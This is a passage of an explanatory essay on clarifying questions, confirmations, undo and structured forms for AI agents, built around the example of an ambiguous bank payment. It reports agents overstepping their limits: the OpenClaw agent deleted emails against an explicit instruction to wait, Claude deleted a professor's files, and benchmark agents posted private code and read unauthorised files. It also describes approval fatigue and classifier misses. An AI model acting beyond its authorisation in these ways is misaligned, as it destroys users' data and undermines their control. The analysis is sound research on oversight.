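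Like entropy, information gain does not reflect how much harm a mistake would do, so a Clarifier trained this way for a bank could learn to ask about the amount but guess the payee. A developer could correct this by weighting the reward by the harm from each error, but would first have to estimate that harm.

### Simulated people and real ones

Simulated users answered the questions in all of this section's experiments on language models. They replied at once, never lost patience, and had access to the full request. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in Ambig-SWE that such a user may be more cooperative than a real one. If a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, a model trained with it learns that vague questions work. The Clarifier's developers therefore used a strict simulator that gave details only in reply to specific and relevant questions.

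The experiments therefore give a fair idea of one side of the rule, how much a correct answer improves the result, but almost none of the other, how much the question burdens the person answering it. The 33 programmers who tried the personalised agent described earlier were real, and they complained of both too few questions and too many.

Repeated questions could also make the answers worse. A customer who has confirmed her landlord's name every month for a year may stop reading the question, just as a doctor tired of alerts may stop reading them. Asking is then as much of a burden as before, but r is lower. This is a reason to ask only in a month when something has changed.

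A simulated user always has a definite goal, which real people often lack. Someone who hasn't planned the toast for Taylor can't yet answer questions about its length or tone. For people like this, Horvitz offers a better model than the question-asking systems. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. He recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. An agent could likewise offer two short openings for the toast, one funny and one sentimental, and find out which the person prefers.

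### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers of general-purpose models can't work out a threshold for every task, so they write guidance. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

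This is close to Horvitz's approach without the numbers. It focuses on the assumptions that would change what the assistant does, but "as appropriate" leaves the threshold to the model.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) leans further towards acting. It expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. They should prefer reversible steps, keep their actions in proportion to the goal and avoid unpleasant surprises, and weigh all this against finishing the task quickly. In terms of the rule, agents should reduce L so that fewer questions are necessary. An agent that moves the files into a new folder can guess which ones the user wanted to keep, because the move can be undone. An instant payment cannot be undone, so the agent has to either ask or guess correctly.

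The instruction to ask may also be easy to override. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec treated stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule. OpenAI explains that context alone can shift a guideline. That suits a user who is plainly in a hurry and wants a rough draft, but it is less suitable for payments. A customer who types "Pay Sam the usual" on her way to a train sounds just as hurried, and paying the wrong person would cost her as much as on any other day.

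Developers can replace such defaults with their own instructions. A bank, which knows far better than OpenAI what a misdirected payment costs, could require the model to ask whenever the payee is unclear.

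## Confirming before acting

An agent asks a clarifying question only if it detects that something is unclear. If an incomplete search turns up only Sam Reid, the plumber, the bank's agent won't ask which Sam the customer means. The customer could still catch the mistake if the agent wrote "Pay Sam Reid £980 on Friday 11 December?" and waited for her answer before sending the command.

This step is a confirmation, in which the agent has already chosen an interpretation but does not act until the customer approves it. A stated assumption, such as the earlier message about her new rent, can contain the same details, but the payment goes ahead unless she objects.

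An agent that asks the customer only when it is unsure interrupts her less often than one that confirms every payment, including the large majority it got right. Confirmation also requires her to compare the message with what she wants, and much of the evidence suggests that people often don't.

### Four ways to confirm a payment

| Kind | What the customer sees or does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
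| Bare prompt | "Are you sure?" | An accidental tap or a change of mind |
| Read-back | "Pay Sam Reid £980 on Friday 11 December?" | A wrong payee, amount or date |
| Preview of effects | "This leaves £140 in the joint account. Your £600 mortgage payment is due on Monday." | Trouble that the request never mentioned |
| Independent re-entry | She types the amount without seeing the agent's figure | An amount that differs from the one she has in mind |

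A bare "Are you sure?" prompt is nearly useless when a payment is about to go to the wrong person. A customer who believes she is paying her landlord will say yes, even if the money is going to her plumber.

A read-back should help her notice the wrong surname. A wrong amount is harder to spot if she doesn't remember whether her rent went up. A preview can reveal a problem that a read-back would miss, such as a payment that is correct in every detail but leaves her short for the mortgage on Monday.

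Re-entry instead requires the customer to produce the answer herself. If she types 950 and the agent has 980, the software stops and shows her both. This should catch most slips of the finger. At the rate of unnoticed errors reported earlier, 3.5% of typed numbers, two independent entries would both be wrong about once in 800 times (0.035²), and the software would miss the error only if both contained the same wrong number.

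Barchard and Pace, cited by Thimbleby and colleagues, found that people who checked their data entries by eye left about 30 times as many errors as people who entered the data twice. People looking over a number they have just typed tend to see the number they meant to type.

Double entry is better at catching slips than mistaken beliefs. If the customer thinks her rent is still £950, she will type £950 both times. Double entry also brings back the work she hoped to avoid, so a bank would probably reserve it for something like a large first payment to a new payee.

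### Making people respond

A designer who fears that people will ignore a message can require them to answer it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this on 1,963 clinicians in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alert concerned orders that combined warfarin with a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group saw a commercial alert that required no response, while the other saw a customised alert that they had to answer but that let them continue with the order.

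| | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Response required | 464 | 25% |
| Passive alert | 560 | 28% |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the alert that demanded a response. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so a moderate benefit and a substantial harm both remain possible. But there was no evidence that requiring a response made clinicians more careful. In Strom's other trial, the nearly hard stop produced the desired response 57% of the time, though for a different pair of drugs.

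One likely reason is habituation, in which people react less to a signal the more often it appears without consequence. If yes is the right answer to 99 prompts out of 100, people learn to say yes before reading the prompt.

Programmers who use coding agents now face approval prompts all day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only three requests in 100 should be rejected.

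An experiment described in the August article is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

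Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the last comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. None of the testers' own work was at risk, either. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But its usage data suggest that programmers tire of prompts on real projects too. By its count, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

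When Claude Code asked users to approve a plan for a whole job, they rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permissions. Part of the difference must be that a plan contains more to disagree with. Plans also appear less often and describe the work at a level where users have opinions. If a bank's agent asked for approval to read the list of payees, then to check the balance, then to look up old payments, the customer would be in the habit of tapping yes by the time it asked to move her money.

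### $444 billion in the wrong box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for weaknesses in its controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

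The order screen had one field for the value of the shares and another for the quantity, measured in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order was thousands of times too large. Both fields accepted large numbers, and the request was valid in the sense used here.

The trader then checked the size of the order, but looked at only one of several figures on the screen. That figure should have been the quantity multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

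A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the order's total value was only that the software couldn't calculate it, for lack of market data. The trader could cancel everything or override all the warnings that allowed it, and chose to override. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which no trader could override and which removed $248 billion from the order.

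One more box appeared, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

The bank's read-back showed the right figure but did not prevent the error. The 711 warnings may have made the last box look like one more obstacle, and the misleading check a few minutes earlier may have already convinced the trader that the order was correct. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion on the day of the error.

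The figure of −58,000,000 was only what the trader had typed with a minus sign in front, so it was not the independent check it appeared to be. An agent's confirmation can have the same defect if the model writes it from the customer's sentence. The message might name Sam Ortiz while the tool call contains Sam Reid. A bank can avoid this by having ordinary code build the confirmation from the command that is about to run.

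### Confirming only the details that matter

If people stop reading prompts when there are too many, a designer can reserve interruptions for serious risks. *Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (2006) describes drug alerts designed this way for 31 medical practices around Boston. Doctors often override alerts because there are too many and they are not specific enough, so the system interrupted doctors only for dangers rated high or critical.

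Voice agents need similar restraint, because someone on the phone can't skim a spoken list. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hippocratic AI system that telephones patients and saves high-stakes fields to the record only after the patient has confirmed them. On the phone, a read-back can catch mishearing as well as misunderstanding, and Mukherjee and colleagues argue that many apparent reasoning failures in such calls start with a misheard drug name or a swapped digit in a reading.

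The system also checks some things without involving the patient. After it books an appointment, for instance, a separate program checks the clinic's scheduler for the booking and fixes any mismatch during the call. The company reports errors in 0.1% of bookings with all its checks running, 13.7% with its main model alone and 23.1% with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The 0.1% figure reflects all the checks together, so it doesn't show how much the patient's confirmation contributes.

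Anthropic's auto mode goes further and takes most approvals away from the user. A second model, acting as a classifier, reviews the riskier actions and blocks those the user doesn't seem to have authorised. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands people had been shown. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

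The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs running on a shared computer system, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block that deletion, because the job might not be the one the user meant, or might belong to someone else. A bank could apply the same rule when an agent has chosen between two payees named Sam.

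In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also has to interpret ordinary language, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the agent it checks.

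### An instruction to wait, and a lock

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. According to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

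The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and she said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. Compaction shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle. Her instruction was part of the conversation, and nothing else enforced it.

The code that runs the model's commands can enforce such a rule by holding every deletion until the user presses a button. Yue wanted suggestions, so a simpler safeguard could have been to give the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it.

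William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus (*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, Tom's Hardware, November 2026). The agent attributed the deletion to its "own carelessness", but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause.

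It would be easy to count both incidents as support for the argument about lost input checks, but neither request had a gap that a form would have filled. Three kinds of failure can look alike to the person who suffers them:

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent takes "Sam" to mean the plumber | A required field, a question or a read-back |
| Disobedience | The agent deletes emails after the user told it to wait | An approval step in code, or no permission to delete |
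| Carelessness | The agent deletes files while renumbering pages | A preview of the changes, backups |

"Disobedience" here describes what happened, not a motive. Of the three, only misunderstanding results from the loss of input checks. A confirmation can help with all of them, but only if it shows what the software will do. Baude could have approved "Renumber the pages?" and still lost his notes, but a preview listing the files to be deleted would have warned him.

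The same distinction matters for a widely quoted figure from October. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. Each task had an instruction, a test for whether the agent had finished, and a list of actions the user had not authorised. The software did not block those actions, so that the researchers could test whether the agents would hold back on their own.

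Four recent models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the combination. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), and it was also 19.1% in the runs that agents completed.

In one task, the user let the agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posted private code there under the user's name. One could say the agent misunderstood "consult". In another, the user clearly asked for a sales-style target figure from the agent's workspace, but the agent searched outside it and read a private finance file. Zhang and colleagues count both cases the same way, so their figure doesn't show how much overstepping a clearer request would have prevented.

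They go too far in also suggesting that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. The test tasks came from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and each put some pressure on the agent to do so again. Nobody has measured the rate in everyday use, which could be much lower.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, which is still high but lower than the 21.6% for the rest. After adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task, their odds of overstepping were 40% lower. Consulting was not randomly assigned, so more cautious runs may have involved both more asking and less overstepping. The simulated user also refused every forbidden proposal, which a person tapping through prompts might not do.

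### Undo instead of confirmation

Many interface designers prefer undo to confirmation because a confirmation interrupts everyone every time, while undo takes effort only when something goes wrong. People also find it easier to judge a result than a proposal. An email program that deletes a message immediately and lets the user restore it is more pleasant to use than one that shows an "Are you sure?" prompt, and it is safer for someone who always says yes.

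For the payment to Sam, the choice depends mostly on attention. The earlier figures were a 1.1% chance of paying the wrong person and a £400 loss if that happens. Suppose that reading a confirmation costs the customer 20p in time and that using undo costs her £1.

| Protection | Average cost per payment |
|---|---|
| None | £4.40 |
| Confirmation that catches 80% of errors | £1.08 |
| Confirmation that catches 20%, because she has stopped reading | £3.72 |
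| Undo, if she notices 90% of errors in time | £0.45 |
| Undo, if she notices half of them in time | £2.21 |

The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why neither undo nor confirmation is always better. Undo works better than a confirmation she reads carefully if she usually notices mistakes, but worse if she often misses them. Both work better than a confirmation she taps through without reading.

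Claude Code already combines checks before an action with the ability to undo it afterward. In auto mode, the agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can review the changes, but deleting something on a shared server has to pass the classifier. Undo worked for Baude, who got his files back through Dropbox after everything else had failed.

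Some actions can't be undone. If an agent posts private code on a forum, deleting the post doesn't erase what readers remember or any copies on their computers. Instant payments are nearly as hard to reverse.

Undo also has to work when someone needs it in a hurry. Yue watched her emails disappear but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. The Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel. Even the delete key, a simple form of undo, can introduce errors on badly designed devices. Thimbleby and colleagues point out that skilled typists press it without conscious thought, so they are unlikely to notice when it removes the wrong thing.

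The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. By then, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss would have been far worse, but the trading program was designed to spread the sales over the day, and other controls had suspended most of the orders. A bank can build in the same kind of delay by holding an unusual payment for an hour and showing the customer the payee's full name in the meantime. A customer whose deposit on a flat is due in ten minutes can't wait an hour, so she would need a confirmation that she actually reads.

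## Putting structure back behind the conversation

A confirmation shows the customer a command that the agent has already put together. Developers can also move the checks earlier by keeping a form behind the conversation that software fills in as she talks. She may never see the form, but the agent can't act until every required field holds a valid value.

Most of these designs run in a loop:

1. A language model reads what the person said and extracts a value for each field it can.
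2. Ordinary code tests the values against the form's rules.
3. If a value is missing or fails a test, the code picks the next field to ask about, and a model puts the question into words.
4. The person answers, and the loop starts again.

For "Pay Sam the usual for the flat on Friday", the code would find two matching payees and no amount, so it would ask which payee and how much. The code decides whether to ask, but if the model makes up an amount in step 1, that amount can still pass the checks.

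### Filling in a form by telephone

People who can't read can still hold a conversation. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (*FormBharo*, 2026) point out that almost every social benefit in India starts with a form, but more than half the women in the poorest fifth of the population can't read. Health workers therefore enrol people one at a time. Dalmia and colleagues built a telephone agent that asks the form's questions in Hindi, and are piloting it in rural Maharashtra to enrol mothers in a programme of care during pregnancy and after birth.

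A speech program transcribes each answer. A language model then extracts every field the caller has covered, so the agent won't ask about something she has already mentioned. Ordinary code checks the values, for example that a phone number has ten digits and that a child's date of birth is in the past. The code also chooses the next question, which a second language model phrases for the caller.

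No caller answers all 12 fields on the form, because a pregnant caller says how many months along she is, while other callers give their baby's name and date of birth. After a few failed attempts at a question, the code skips a field such as the clinic's name but ends the call if the missing field is the district. A caller can also answer "I don't know" to an optional question and move on, whereas a blank box on a paper form doesn't show whether the person lacked the answer or overlooked the question.

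The researchers tested the system with scripted answers that five Hindi-speaking women recorded under four conditions, including background noise and different speaking speeds. They combined the recordings into 960 simulated calls and tried 11 language models for the extraction, first with accurate transcripts and then with transcripts from speech software.

When the transcripts were accurate, the code corrected many of the models' errors. Gemini 3 Flash handled 96.0% of turns correctly but ended with every field right, because all its errors came from sending a number as text, which the code converted. GPT-4.1 handled 85.1% of turns correctly and ended with 96.0% of fields right. Turn and field accuracy aren't fully comparable, since a turn also failed if the model's spoken acknowledgement was poor.

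Transcription errors did more damage. With the speech program the researchers chose, the median model captured 91.8% of fields, about seven points fewer than with accurate transcripts, and GLM-5.1 fell by 41 points. GPT-5.5, the best model at single turns with accurate transcripts, came tenth of 11 at filling in the form from real ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose for its balance of accuracy, speed and cost, captured 92.5% of fields. A call covers between eight and eleven fields, so roughly two values are wrong or missing in every three calls.

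The rules can't catch most mishearings. If the speech program gets one digit of a phone number wrong, the number still has ten digits and passes. A misheard answer can also make the code skip later questions. If the system records a pregnant caller as not pregnant, the code never asks how many months along she is.

A live call might go better than the test, because the scripted callers never answered a question twice. When the code rejects a nine-digit number, a real caller can repeat it. But the caller gets little chance to notice a wrong digit, since the researchers marked down the agent's replies for repeating the caller's answer. Avoiding repetition keeps calls short but leaves out the kind of read-back that the Hippocratic AI system uses for high-stakes fields. Dalmia and colleagues accept that a larger rollout would need ways to confirm or correct what the agent has recorded.

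### Forms that software may not finish by guessing

Hospital and insurance staff spend much of their time copying details from one system into another. In that work, an invented value can be worse than a blank, because the next person can see that a blank needs an answer. In *CLAIRE*, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) propose a system with strict limits on how it may fill a gap. It can only reformat a value or use a correction already in the record. If neither works, it stops and passes the case to a staff member, who also reviews the drafts it completes.

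CLAIRE has four parts. The Selector finds the visible fields and any that appear only after a certain answer. The Filler matches values from the record to those fields, the Validator tests the result, and the Error Corrector makes the permitted repairs before the Validator runs again.

Keerthana and Gupta tested it on five kinds of made-up form, including patient intake and insurance claims. They used 500 clean records and a copy of the set in which many records had faults such as reversed dates and negative amounts.

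| Version | Forms fully correct, clean records | Forms fully correct, records with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% |
| Without the Validator | 100% | 50% |
| Without the schema | 20% | 20% |
| Matching visible labels only | 15% | 15% |

The perfect scores are much less impressive than they look. The system prompted a small language model but discarded its output and used rules to choose every action. The researchers also picked faults that their rules could handle. The records were already structured, so the test left out the hard step of working out what a person meant. The test does show that removing a validator makes no difference until the data contain errors, so a developer who tests only on clean examples could easily miss the effect.

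In a separate test, two models had to work out which value belonged in each field. On clean records, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed 31% of forms correctly from the labels alone and 81% when it also had the schema and several rounds to work in. On faulty records, it completed 23% correctly from the labels, 48% with the schema and 90% when it was also given the corrections. Part of the gain probably came from extra information in these schemas, which listed alternative names for each field and where in the record to find its value.

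Keerthana and Gupta also estimate that the system would save staff about two and a half minutes per case. They calculated this from assumed times for each step and didn't time any staff.

### Taking a prescription apart and putting it back together

Pharmacies have tried the same approach on doctors' free-text directions, whose gaps and contradictions were the main evidence on early checks. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system Amazon Pharmacy tested that rewrites a doctor's direction for the patient. A technician checks the result, and then a pharmacist does.

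MEDIC first uses hundreds of rules to expand abbreviations and tidy the text. A small language model then labels the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Finally, ordinary code uses a drug database to put the parts together in a standard order. If the doctor left out the route and the database lists only one for that drug, the code adds it.

The code stops and suggests nothing if it finds any of these problems:

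- a part that conflicts with the database, such as "apply" for a tablet;
- two values for the same part;
- a dose with no verb, for drugs that need one;
- no frequency;
- no dose for a tablet or capsule.

The last rule would stop the earlier prescription for atenolol tablets that said only "BID".

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model trained on 1.5 million past directions and an early version of Claude with ten examples in its prompt, both of which wrote the whole direction themselves. Reviewers checked the suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted errors that a pharmacist would have had to send back. The trained model made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31), and Claude made 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64).

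MEDIC outperformed the trained model because it stopped on some prescriptions instead of making a suggestion. On the roughly 80% for which MEDIC did make a suggestion, the trained model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. On the rest, the trained model still made suggestions, with misleadingly high confidence. A pharmacy might have done better still by applying MEDIC's stop rules to the trained model's output, but the researchers didn't report testing that.

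After Amazon Pharmacy put MEDIC into use, the number of direction errors that pharmacists caught before they reached patients fell by 33% (26% to 40%). This was a before-and-after comparison with an older automated system, so other changes may have contributed. Amazon also employed several of the researchers. MEDIC also compares what technicians type with the doctor's original. It flagged 95.1% of past mistakes in tests, but Pais and colleagues report that it didn't match that rate in daily use.

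The language models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Current ones would probably make fewer of these errors, but the reason for adding rules may still apply. In Stanford University's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, one of the researchers, explains that training hardly penalises a model for small errors such as changing "weekly" to "daily", which can kill a patient taking methotrexate.

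Later research has moved to other languages and tasks. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025) uses language models to extract the parts of French dosage instructions. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* compares ways of finding a patient's daily dose. Its data included directions from which nobody could work out a dose, so a method also had to recognise when there was nothing to extract. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, a small model that could look up reference material received higher correctness ratings than the same model without it, though the difference could be due to chance.

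### A small form in the middle of a task

Building a separate loop for every task takes a lot of work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, offers a general mechanism called elicitation. In the July version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a tool that needs more information returns a message and a small schema instead of a result. The person's app turns the schema into a form, collects the answers and calls the tool again with them.

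Suppose the bank's payment tool works this way and accepts whatever the customer has said so far. The payment to Sam could then go as follows.

1. The agent calls the tool with the payee "Sam", the date 11 December and no amount.
2. The bank's code finds two payees called Sam and a missing amount, so it returns a request for a form.
3. The banking app shows the customer both Sams and an empty box for the amount.
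4. She taps Sam Ortiz, looks up her rent and types 980.
5. The app checks her answers against the schema and repeats the original call with them attached.
6. The bank's code checks the answers again, along with the date and the balance, and sends her to the bank's own page to approve the payment.

The request in step 2 would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "mode": "form",
  "message": "The bank needs two details to pay Sam on Friday 11 December.",
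  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee":  { "type": "string", "title": "Which Sam?",
                  "enum": ["Sam Ortiz", "Sam Reid"] },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "title": "Amount in pounds",
                  "minimum": 0.01, "maximum": 5000 }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The customer answers two questions instead of filling in five fields, and no model has to work out what "the usual" means.

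Approval happens on the bank's page because MCP forbids tools from using these forms to request passwords or payment credentials. To collect those, the tool must send the person to a web page, where her details don't pass through the model. The app must also show which tool sent the request and let her change her answers before she sends them.

The user can submit the form, decline it or close it without choosing, and the tool receives a different reply in each case. A user who closes the form may just have been interrupted, so closing it isn't treated as a decision to decline.

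The forms are deliberately simple. They can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no questions and choices from a list, but not a table of several payments. The tool's own code has to handle rules that link fields. If the customer chose a monthly payment, for example, the bank might have to send a second form for the end date.

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to the apps people use them in, has a similar feature. It became a stable part of the standard in July, according to Agent Client Protocol's *elicitation stabilized* (2026). The agent can send a form even when no tool has asked for one. The documentation recommends that the app validate the answers and the agent validate them again.

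The Agent Client Protocol keeps these questions separate from requests for permission. "Which Sam?" is a request for information, while "May I send the money?" calls for a decision about security, and a person might want to approve some actions permanently but still be asked the questions. But the protocol lets an agent fall back on a default if someone declines or closes a form. If the bank's agent did this and paid £950 without saying so, it would again be acting on an unstated assumption, even though it had noticed the gap and asked.

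### Questions that the model writes itself

Many coding agents use something simpler than a form. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a tool that lets Claude pause its work and ask up to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes the questions and options, while the developer decides how to display them and can add an "Other" box for typed answers.

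*Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) presents a version for Java programmers that works with models from several companies. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes a similar tool built into the company's coding agent.

Multiple-choice questions could help people who would recognise an answer but not think of it unprompted. The customer may not remember what she pays her landlord, but she could probably choose between "£950, the usual amount until October" and "£980, last month's payment". With only an empty box, she would have to look it up. But if her landlord has just raised the rent to £1,000, she might wrongly pick £980 because it is the most recent figure listed.

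Some of these questions never reach a person. According to Anthropic, Claude's question tool isn't available to subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for parts of a job. A developer who ran the coding agent Cursor from a Python program found that its questions never appeared. A reply in *Cursor python sdk use* explains that, in such local runs, the software filters the questions out and declines them automatically.

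The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar gap. *Elicitation*, a guide to its Python software, notes that an app that is itself an agent may generate the answers instead of asking its user. The bank's form would then come back with a valid payee and amount, both chosen by a model. Checking the answers against the schema doesn't show who gave them, so a bank that relies on elicitation needs the approval step on its own page.

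### Valid commands that don't help

All these checks test whether a command has the right form, and an agent can pass them without understanding the request. A small experiment from March shows how much correct form and understanding can differ. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model eight tasks that involved finding software faults, with tools for searching logs, reading files and running tests. They described the tools in three ways: in ordinary prose, as JSON schemas, and as JSON schemas with detailed error messages for invalid calls. All three descriptions contained the same rules.

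| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but unhelpful calls | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemas reduced invalid calls by almost a third, but valid but unhelpful calls more than tripled. An unhelpful call might search the wrong log or repeat a search that had already found nothing. Invalid and unhelpful calls together came to 6.32 per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the model wasted about as many steps either way. The average run allowed only seven steps, which left almost none for useful work.

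This is weak evidence about the agents that banks and hospitals might use. The experiment tested only one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards and never completed a task. A more capable model might use the steps it saved by making fewer invalid calls to finish the task. The detailed error messages made no difference to the averages, but a model this small may not have been able to use them. Sigdel and Baral call the study a pilot and limit their conclusions to this model.

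The pilot is more useful as a warning about measurement. A developer who counted only rejected calls would have concluded that the schemas made the agent considerably better. The bank could make the same mistake if it judged its agent by how rarely the payment program returned an error, because the program returns no error when the agent pays the wrong Sam.

### The question nobody thought to ask

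When the agent writes a form's questions itself, they can cover only the gaps it has noticed. An agent that takes "Sam" to mean the plumber won't offer the landlord as an option, so the form can look complete and still contain the agent's misunderstanding.

Tzolov's demonstration probably contains a case of this. Someone asks which EU country to visit next, and the agent offers choices about interests, season and budget before recommending Portugal, Greece and Slovenia. Tzolov writes that this took no assumptions. But "next" suggests that the person has already visited at least one country, and the shortened exchange doesn't show the agent asking which, so it may have recommended somewhere they had already been.

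Structured questions might even make such an omission harder to notice. A customer who is asked only for the payee and the amount may reasonably assume the bank needs nothing else. If the agent never asks which account to use, she may not think of her mortgage money until the rent has gone out of the joint account. None of the studies here tested whether people are more likely to overlook a missing question in a form than in a conversation.

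The objection is much weaker when someone wrote the form in advance. In FormBharo, the charity ARMMAN designed the enrolment form, and the model can't remove the district question even if it seems unimportant. Pharmacists helped write MEDIC's stop rules. The bank's payment tool could likewise always require an account, however the agent interpreted the customer's sentence.

Even then, the agent has to choose the right form. In the earlier example, the agent sent Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request it. A payment form would have had a valid payee, amount and date, but the user could have caught the mistake if the form had a clear title such as "Send money".

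Forms written in advance also cover only tasks that somebody foresaw. If the customer wants a payment to wait for her salary, she has to rely on the agent to ask what it should do if the salary is late. The objection is a good reason not to treat the agent's questions as a full check, since they may miss something, but in the tests of clarifying questions, agents often did much better when they could ask.

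A bank can set the required fields itself and let the agent add questions about anything unusual. Anthropic's question tool doesn't let developers add their own questions, so the bank would need a separate form for the required fields.

It could also show the customer the whole payment instead of only the missing details. She could then notice that the money would come from the joint account, even if the agent had not asked which account to use. Pre-filling every field would save her the most work, and MCP recommends that apps fill in any default value a tool supplies. But the experiments with confirmations suggest that people often approve what is already on the screen. The bank might do better to fill in the account and the date but leave the payee blank whenever more than one Sam is on the list.
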